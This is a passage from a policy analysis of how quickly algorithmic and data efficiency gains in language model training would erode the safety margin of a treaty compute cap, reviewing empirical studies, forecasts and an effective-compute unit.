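The other way to address the objection is to include differences between developers in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, do this with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its compute, its release period and its developer. Each major developer gets its own constant, which absorbs any lasting advantage in methods, and smaller developers share constants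 by size group.

They find that the progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year, and a tenfold margin would last about 1.9 years. On a mathematics test, the factor is 11, or about 4.4× a year. These rates are close to the earlier estimates, which suggests that lasting differences between developers did not distort those estimates much.

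The details are less reassuring. In the main regression, all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. The result also depends heavily on the choice of models. The implied gain is only 2.2× for the 122 models from major developers, too small to distinguish from no gain, but about 50× for the larger half of those models (both figures are calculated from the paper's coefficients). A constant for each developer can't capture an advantage that changes over time, so Whitfill's objection still applies to changes within a company.

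Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers. That is 1.8 OOMs, or 3.7 years of progress at 3× a year. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. A cap has to hold against the best methods in use, so a margin based on average methods could be nearly two OOMs too small. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from good datasets or from learning from larger models, which the estimate counts as efficiency.

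Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of efficiency progress, three of them for training, into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. He studies whether AI could speed up AI research without more compute, so he gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model, which can fall faster or slower than the compute needed to train one.

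### The estimates in years

The table shows how long one factor of ten in the margin would last under each estimate, using unrounded rates where the studies give them.

| Study | Gain in efficiency per year | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
| The same, with updated data | 3× (1.5–64×) | 2.1 (0.6–5.7) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, average of three families | 6× (1–50×) | 1.3 (0.6 to no limit) |
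| The same, LLaMA 3.1 only | 20× (7–50×) | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
| The same, one line through all models | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | 2.3 (1.2–24) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9–37×) | 1.8 (0.6–3.5) |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | 1.9 |
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 2.5 (1.1–5.5) |

The intervals mostly reflect noise in the data and the choice of model family. They understate the true uncertainty because they assume that the basic formula is correct, including its assumption that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, and because they don't account for Whitfill's bias.

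When setting a cap, the fast end of each interval matters more than the slow end, because a margin that runs out early defeats its purpose, which is worse than losing some useful AI to a margin that lasts too long. A ten-year margin requires 4.3 OOMs at the 2024 study's central rate and 8 OOMs at the fast end of its original interval. It requires 7.8 OOMs at the 2025 study's 6× a year and 17 OOMs at 50×.

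## Tracking the cheapest model at each level of capability

A simpler method than regression is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then find later models that reached it with less training compute. The rate of progress is the yearly fall in the lowest compute so far. This method needs almost no formula linking capability to compute and dates, whereas a regression depends on one that may be wrong. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used this approach on image classifiers in 2020.

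This method measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For recent language models, most central estimates are between 10× and 20× a year, several times the historical baseline of 3×. At those rates, a tenfold margin would last nine to twelve months. But some of this progress comes from learning from stronger models, so these rates do not apply to every margin.

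### One line for each score

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index was at the time the average of ten tests. For each score threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), he listed every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.

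| Score reached | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January – September 2025 |
| 40 | 17× | 6 | January – September 2025 |
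| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | August – September 2025 |

The median slope is 16× a year, so a tenfold margin lasts ten months. Scher also calculated a mean, using subjective weights that favour the lines he trusted more and leaving out the top three. This gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×, and at that rate a tenfold margin lasts less than seven months. Drawing on earlier studies as well, his overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A tenfold margin would then last nine months, with a range from five months to 3.3 years.

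The 60× depends heavily on the line for 45 points. Without it, the weighted mean falls to about 25× (calculated from the published slopes). That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 points and used much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The drop occurred because Grok 3 had used far more compute than it took to reach 45 points at the time, not because someone invented a much better method that week.

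The line for 20 points is probably the best guide. It starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, and covers eight models over 28 months. The compute needed to score 20 points fell by a factor of about 9 a year, though leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 8× and 33×. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1.3 orders of magnitude below GPT-4's estimated compute. At 9× a year, the compute needed would fall from GPT-4's level to the cap in about 17 months.

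The method also tends to select errors, because a model is likely to end up on the line if someone has underestimated its compute. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year until Scher corrected a few such entries.

### A check with two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, the usual approximation gives

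1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This was a strong model for its time, "within striking distance of GPT-4o" according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later and did better on the tests. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so training it takes much less compute. Scher puts its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much as the earlier model.

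An elevenfold fall in 7.5 months equals about 47× a year, even without counting the better results. MIRI's cap would have prohibited the first model and allowed the second. So a margin of 0.9 orders of magnitude below Qwen2.5-72B would have lasted less than eight months.

This is only one pair, which Scher chose partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and he estimates that this cost about $38, compared with $3.40. So although the newer model was 11 times cheaper to train, running it on the tests was about 11 times more expensive. Reasoning cannot explain the whole saving, because the two base models also had very similar scores before any training in reasoning.

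### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, criticised the analysis in an online exchange with Scher. He argued that the results came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe that xAI and Meta used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make almost any later model look efficient by comparison. He proposed one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

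Scher had already recalculated each line with one model left out at a time. Without Grok 3, the line for 45 points still fell by 3.5 OOMs a year, and Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model on its line. When he removed both models from the whole analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but still thought the fall in the mean was large for two models. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

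Shah also saw the spread of the slopes as a sign that the method was unreliable. When Scher used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI was confident about, individual lines ranged from 1.2× to 19,000× a year. When he included the least certain estimates, one line exceeded 10¹⁶× a year. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to distrust any particular number, including his own, but that even the low results were mostly above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

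Another objection was that developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Scher acknowledged both problems. The effect may be modest. Ho and colleagues compared tests on which developers publish their own scores with tests on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about doubling training compute at the study's average k, and the difference could have been due to chance. If tuning had added a factor of two over two years, a measured rate of 16× a year would really be about 11×.

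The last disagreement was about reasoning models, which use more compute when they run. Shah said catch-up progress is meant to measure the cost of getting a given benefit, and training compute no longer tracks that cost well. Scher answered that running costs are small compared with the budgets of people who could do serious harm. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah agreed that such sums would not matter if today's tasks were catastrophically risky, but he thought models were still far from that point and that running costs do matter for the most valuable tasks they can do now.

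Scher's choice seems right for a cap on training compute. A developer who saves training compute by letting the model reason for longer uses up part of the margin, whatever the answers cost. Shah's objection would matter more if a treaty also limited the compute used to run models, as Aguirre proposes.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah didn't think a bet was worth the time and gave a forecast of his own. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its index score in Scher's data was 65.9. They predicted the least training compute with which any model would reach 65 points by 29 September 2026:

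| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× |

The two had disagreed less than they thought. Shah added that this target would tend to overstate catch-up progress as he understood it.

The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because the scale no longer exists. Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in version 4.0, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. More versions followed. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in August, the best model scored 63, so no model had reached 65.

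The starting point may also be wrong. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, a third-party copy of the company's data, lists ten test results for the DeepSeek model, with an arithmetic mean of 57 points. If these are the results that made up the old index, the model had not reached 65 when the forecasts began.

Someone could still test the substance of the forecasts by running the old tests on recent small models whose training compute is known. They could instead use Epoch AI's capability index, on which the reference model scores 144 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*). The compute in Scher's central forecast would be enough to train a model with about 1.8 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the amount used for Qwen2.5. Shah's would be enough for a model with 2.8 billion.

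The public evidence since then is suggestive at best. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had come within one index point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. This result probably doesn't count towards either forecast. If all 27 billion parameters are active, training would pass 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP after 1.2 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

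### The same method with other data

Ho and colleagues had run nearly the same analysis in an appendix to their 2025 study, using their own capability scale. They sorted models into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to each band in which at least three models had successively lowered the compute needed. Across the ten bands that qualified, the compute needed fell by a median of about 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 400×.

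They trusted this less than their main estimate of 6× and gave an example of how it can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around five times less compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times. The newsletter post from Epoch AI makes the same criticism of trend lines based on a handful of models. Scher countered that the shortage of data is worse for the main estimate, with its few Llama models. Both criticisms are fair. A median near 10× from a different capability scale gives some support to the lower part of Scher's range.

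Prices offer another check, since developers publish what they charge but often keep their training compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the cost of running three standard tests on models available between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell. They looked mainly at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of graduate-level science and 11.7 on a mathematics test. The estimate for a software test was 4.7, but its interval included no progress.

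To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers repeated the analysis with models that anyone can download. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profits low. They then divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which left about 3× a year, with 90% intervals from roughly 1.5× to 8×. Commercial prices are a poor guide without such adjustments. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% in a single day.

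The 3× is for running a model, so it does not confirm the historical rate for training, although *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out how closely the two agree. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size is proportional to the compute needed to run it, and to the square root of the compute needed to train it. If running compute falls 3×, training compute should then fall 3², or 9×. That is close to the 10× from direct observation, although the rule fails for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

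The price study also found that prices fell 31× a year for models in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7× a year in the lowest. If training compute behaves the same way, the compute needed falls fastest for the newest capabilities, which is a problem for a cap meant to keep them out of reach. Ho and colleagues' data do not show this pattern, since the falls in their two highest bands were only 2×.

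### Which rate a margin needs

Several things could explain why catch-up progress is faster than the 3× of the historical studies. Researchers may have started finding better methods more quickly, but public contests to train a small model to a fixed standard show little sign of that. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change of pace in two series of records from such contests, even though language models had contributed to some of the records. Another possible reason is that Scher's data include gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

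A more important reason may be distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and used 3% as much training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Rivals also catch up more easily because they know the goal is achievable, and sometimes know how the leader reached it.

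It is unclear how much of the measured rate comes from distillation. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their main analysis, the rate was 5× a year instead of 6×, so distillation had no clear effect. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and some models classed as undistilled may in fact be distilled. Scher sees no good reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up progress, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones.

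The most important point for setting a margin is that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing capability but cannot by itself produce a new one. According to the Epoch AI post, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation won't take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP past the best existing model. Going further depends on frontier progress, the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability achievable with a given amount of compute.

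The right rate depends on whether anyone has already built a model at the danger point. If an existing model turns out to be dangerous and the cap is below it, the buffer should be based on the rate of catch-up progress. The 2.7 OOMs between MIRI's cap and Grok 4 would last 2.8 years at 9× a year and 2.1 years at 20×, compared with 5.7 years at 3×. Governments could slow catch-up by restricting access to the strongest models, as companies sometimes do already. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. But nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

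If the danger point is beyond every existing model, there is no dangerous model to distil, so frontier progress is the better guide, but its rate is harder to measure. The regressions in the previous section come closer to measuring it than Scher's lines do, though they also include models that may have learned from others. Ho and colleagues also directly measured how capability rose among models with similar training compute. The median rise was 0.4 units a year. Near 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of MIRI's cap, it was about 0.3, the same as in their main analysis.

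MIRI's cap combines the two situations, because it is below the training compute of existing models and, MIRI hopes, further below that of dangerous ones. Suppose a made-up danger point of 10²⁸ FLOP, catch-up progress of 20× a year and frontier progress of 3× a year. The cap is then four orders of magnitude below the danger point, with 2.7 of them below Grok 4's training compute and 1.3 above it.

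- If developers at the cap can first catch up with Grok 4 and then improve on the result at the frontier rate, the buffer is 2.1 + 2.7 = 4.8 years.
- If the savings from distillation are useless beyond Grok 4's level, better methods have to cover all four OOMs, which takes 8.4 years.
- If the catch-up rate applied all the way, the buffer would be 3.1 years.

The first calculation seems the safest of the three for planning as long as no dangerous model exists, because a distilled model may well be a good starting point for further training. The calculation stops being safe if anyone trains a model beyond the danger point, secretly or under an exemption, and others can learn from its outputs. The final 1.3 OOMs would then last one year instead of 2.7.

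## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Records of past models show how fast the required compute fell, but not how much of the fall came from new methods and how much came from using a few inventions in ever larger runs. A cap should stop the second kind of savings from growing. Experiments can separate the two because the researcher chooses both the method and the size of the run.

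*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most direct attempt to measure where efficiency gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues first published it in November 2025 and have since revised several of its numbers, so older reviews quote different ones. They find that most innovations saved little compute and that two changes, both of which save more in larger runs, account for most of the progress they can explain. On their figures, setting the cap ten times below the danger point would give about three years of margin instead of two. But they used tiny models and ran no experiments on data, which may be the larger source of gains.

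### Removing one innovation at a time

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

No single component doubled efficiency. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67×, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Different schedules for reducing the size of those adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

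The combined gain was also smaller than expected. Multiplying the individual estimates predicts that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because the other parts no longer fit the engine, so the comparison would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

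Estimating r by listing published improvements and multiplying their gains together will therefore overstate it. Here the error in the margin would be 0.44 orders of magnitude, or 11 months at 3× a year.

The researchers took rough values from earlier studies for three other sources of gains that they did not test: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to 76×. The historical trend of Ho and colleagues implies 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

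### A gain that grows with the size of the run

The missing factor could come from scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and plotted prediction error against compute. Each design's results fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes once the unavoidable error is subtracted. Parallel lines mean one design has the same advantage at every size, and a steeper line means that design's advantage grows with size.

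The lines for the modern Transformer and a 2017-style Transformer were almost parallel, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope either. The LSTM's line was clearly flatter. (Sanderson and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the switch from LSTMs might have such an effect.) The fitted formulas are

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 / X^0.067

Transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 / X^0.093

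where X is the training compute and 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. As before, f(X) is the compute-equivalent gain over an old method that uses X operations, in this case the LSTM.

The formulas give very different gains at two training sizes:

- An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP has an error 3.36 above the minimum. A Transformer reaches the same error with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so f(10¹⁶) is about 7.
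- An LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP would have an error 1.33 above the minimum. A Transformer would need only 2.95 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so f(10²²) is about 340.

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. The first size is within the range of the experiments, but the second is at least 100,000 times larger than any LSTM run in them, so the gain at that size is an extrapolation.

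A small test can therefore badly underestimate how much a new method will shrink a margin. In this example, a test at 10¹⁶ FLOP would show a loss of 0.85 OOM, but the loss at 10²² FLOP would be 2.5 OOMs.

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to the way developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues put most extra compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using published formulas and did not measure it.

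### How much of past progress this explains

The researchers extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they assign to notable training runs in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency by 352×, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7× and everything else by 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000×. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over roughly the same period may have been only 20×.

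The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the fitted slopes. If Whitfill is right about selection bias, the 22,000× figure is too high, and some of the remaining factor may not exist.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how a single invention can look like steady progress. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the size of 2018 training runs and 10N times as efficient at the size of 2025 runs, and nobody improved the methods in between. A study comparing models across those years would report a tenfold gain, or about 1.4× a year, but there would have been no gain if runs had stayed at their 2018 size.

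The total of 3,360× depends heavily on how it is estimated, though. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× for the same period, about twice as much, in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. In the current version, they also vary the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. If the curves still have to match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If those gains were spread evenly over the 11 years, a tenfold margin would last 4.1 years at the low end of the range and 2.4 years at the high end. If the curves don't have to match the experiments at that point, the total ranges from 17× to over two million.

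These problems are hard to avoid in such a small study. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. The Epoch AI post in effect calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude "heroic", and points out that scale dependence might change with scale. The researchers also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and say that more careful tuning might narrow the gap.

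Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the kind of LSTM that was standard before it and left out later versions. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernised LSTM reached a lower training error than a Transformer for the same compute. Part of the Transformer's measured advantage may therefore come from using an older LSTM in the comparison. The finding also suggests that a gain of that size does not depend on discovering one particular design.

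The best evidence that gains depend on scale in larger runs comes from mixture-of-experts models, for which Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant gain of 2×. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain over ordinary models grew with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens. The model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed the one that used 6.1 billion, with less than a seventh of the compute.

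That experiment was roughly as large as the 2023 runs that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to. Using a gain of 7× instead of 2× would raise their total to about 11,800×, much closer to 22,000×. However, some of the improvements in mixture-of-experts design came after 2023, so not all of them belong in the comparison.

### What this would mean at a fixed cap

The Epoch AI post uses an earlier version of the LSTM results to calculate an efficiency gain of 2.23× a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, efficiency gains take 2.9 years to offset a tenfold reduction in compute, compared with 2.1 years at 3× a year. Closing the 2.7 OOM gap between MIRI's cap and Grok 4 takes 7.8 years instead of 5.7. The current total of 3,360× gives almost the same result, 2.1× a year and 3.1 years per factor of ten.

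But these averages cover a period that includes the switch to the Transformer, which cannot happen again. Without that switch, the paper's figures give a gain of about 9.5× between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5× a year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last six years. If the Chinchilla correction is also excluded as a one-off, the gain over the period falls to 2.6×, and a tenfold margin would last 14 years.

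Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a cap such as MIRI's would work better than its designers assumed. It cites figures from an older version of the paper, in which efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 if training runs grew as they actually did, and 155× if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second, so a tenfold margin below the danger point would last 1.9 years or 3.6 years.

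The second figure does not apply to MIRI's cap, which is a million times higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought notes that each level of compute has its own doubling time. If the fitted lines hold, the Transformer's advantage is much larger at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10¹⁸, so over the years that include its invention, efficiency would have doubled faster on average at 10²⁴. A cap prevents the gain from growing as runs get bigger, but developers would still get the full benefit of a new invention at 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as they adopted it.

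Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Under a cap, the margin might last much longer than the historical average implies, until someone finds another invention like the Transformer. A gain of 352× is 2.5 OOMs, nearly the whole gap between MIRI's cap and Grok 4. A government that estimated r from the periods of small refinements would have almost no warning of such a gain.

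The slower rates therefore suggest a longer buffer, but they only weakly support choosing a smaller margin. They also cover only pre-training. The rate depends on which old model is the reference, which is a problem for any legal unit based on efficiency.

### Better data as the main source

There is less reason to expect a cap to slow progress if most of the gains came from data, since developers can improve a dataset without enlarging the run. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that they did. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he describes as practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training set-up but vastly better in performance. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, made to resemble the tasks used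 to test models. As further evidence, Millidge cites two data-labelling companies that each earn around $1 billion a year, mostly, he thinks, from AI developers.

He admits that this rests on experience rather than detailed evidence. To see where the gains come from, he proposes training models with an old and a new recipe on an old and a new dataset, using the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since done roughly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. They could not use prediction error, because it is not comparable between models trained on different text.

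At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data alone improved efficiency 12.0× and the newer recipes alone improved it 3.7×. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. At that rate, a tenfold margin below the danger point would last 5.1 years. The combined gain is far less than the 44× predicted by multiplying the two separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar for the parts of a Transformer.

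This study seems to be the closest thing to a larger follow-up of the earlier one. Its largest runs used more than ten times the compute of the LSTM experiments, but were still 100,000 times below MIRI's cap. It covers only changes made after the switch to the Transformer, so it cannot test the largest gain in the earlier study. Patel and Han also say that their set-up would miss recipe changes that matter mainly in large runs, such as those that keep training stable. They left out synthetic data and data written by experts, so 1.57× is probably too low for developers who use both.

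A cruder comparison also gives data the largest share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it and cost $73. Its guess is that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from running the same operations more efficiently. Only the data and the learning algorithms reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40× in seven years. At that rate, a tenfold margin below the danger point would be used up in 4.4 years.

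Gains from data may also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction, shrinking as models grow. Small models have little capacity, so removing poor text helps them, while larger models can learn something even from poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if trained for long enough. Some even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

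This does little to protect a cap. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for their full collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data might beat using a standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a million times MIRI's cap, so developers below the cap could keep benefiting from better filters. The supply of web text is a more likely limit. Patel and Han note that most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and that careful selection can bring only limited gains. They did not test whether artificial data can take over from web text.

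The Epoch AI post concludes that data and scale-dependent methods are both important, though it is unclear whether either can explain the full rate of progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the writer's best guess of 10× a year implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose algorithms do not look very different. In February 2026, he also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. That year is the closest thing to a trial of a cap on training compute.

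## Effective compute as the unit for stating a margin

A treaty could account for better data and algorithms by stating its cap in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date). The raw FLOP a developer could use would then fall automatically as methods improved. The drafts by Miotti, MIRI and Aguirre all count raw FLOP, so the nearest precedents for effective compute are the safety policies of AI companies.

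### How the permitted compute would fall

Let C₀ be the cap in FLOP of the reference year, and E the efficiency gained since then. A developer may use

permitted raw FLOP = C₀ / E

If methods improve by a factor of r every year, E is rᵗ after t years. Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 terms and methods improve by about 3.2× a year, which is half an order of magnitude. In 2028, E is 10 and the largest legal run is 10²³ raw FLOP. That run should produce a model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. If the cap were instead fixed at 10²⁴ raw FLOP, it would allow ten times as much effective compute by 2028.

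The table continues the example and adds a faster rate. The times are for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, running at the speed MIRI assumes.

| Year | Largest legal run at 3.2× a year | Time on 16 H100s | Largest legal run at 10× a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2027 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 7.6 months | 10²³ | 73 days |
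| 2028 | 10²³ | 73 days | 10²² | 7 days |
| 2029 | 3.2 × 10²² | 23 days | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 2030 | 10²² | 7 days | 10²⁰ | 2 hours |

At the slower rate, the ban would begin at 10²² FLOP by 2030, the level at which monitoring only begins under MIRI's draft, and a small private cluster could break the ban in a week. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to come down as well. A raw cap doesn't avoid this problem, because a secret run becomes just as dangerous under either unit, and under a raw cap it may also be legal.

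Because the cap falls along with the danger point, the time buffer depends on how well someone measures E. If efficiency really improves by a factor of r a year but the official figure rises by only s, the margin shrinks by log₁₀(r/s) OOMs a year, and

t = m / log₁₀(r/s)

If true progress is 10× a year and the official figure is 3×, a margin of two OOMs lasts 3.8 years, compared with two years under a fixed raw cap. If the official figure is exactly right, the margin never runs out. If it is too high, the limit falls faster than safety requires.

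### Two ways to measure it

The first way uses a scaling curve. A laboratory fixes a reference recipe (the model design, data and training procedure of a given date), trains models of several sizes with it, and plots their scores against compute. It then takes a newer model's score and reads off the curve how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach that score. That amount is the newer model's effective compute.

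Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models implies that efficiency improved by 2–5× a year. Over the roughly five years between the two models, that compounds to a total gain of about 30× to 3,000×. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms would therefore have become a raw limit of between about 3 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²² FLOP.

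Under a cap, reading scores off the curve would also require extrapolation, because a good new model trained at the limit would score higher than any legal run of the reference recipe. The laboratory can avoid this by training one reference model at the cap while that is still legal and keeping its score. In later years, it looks for the smallest run of the best new recipe that matches that score. The size of that run is the new raw limit, and every run in the search is legal or very nearly so. The tests don't have to get harder either, because the score to match stays the same.

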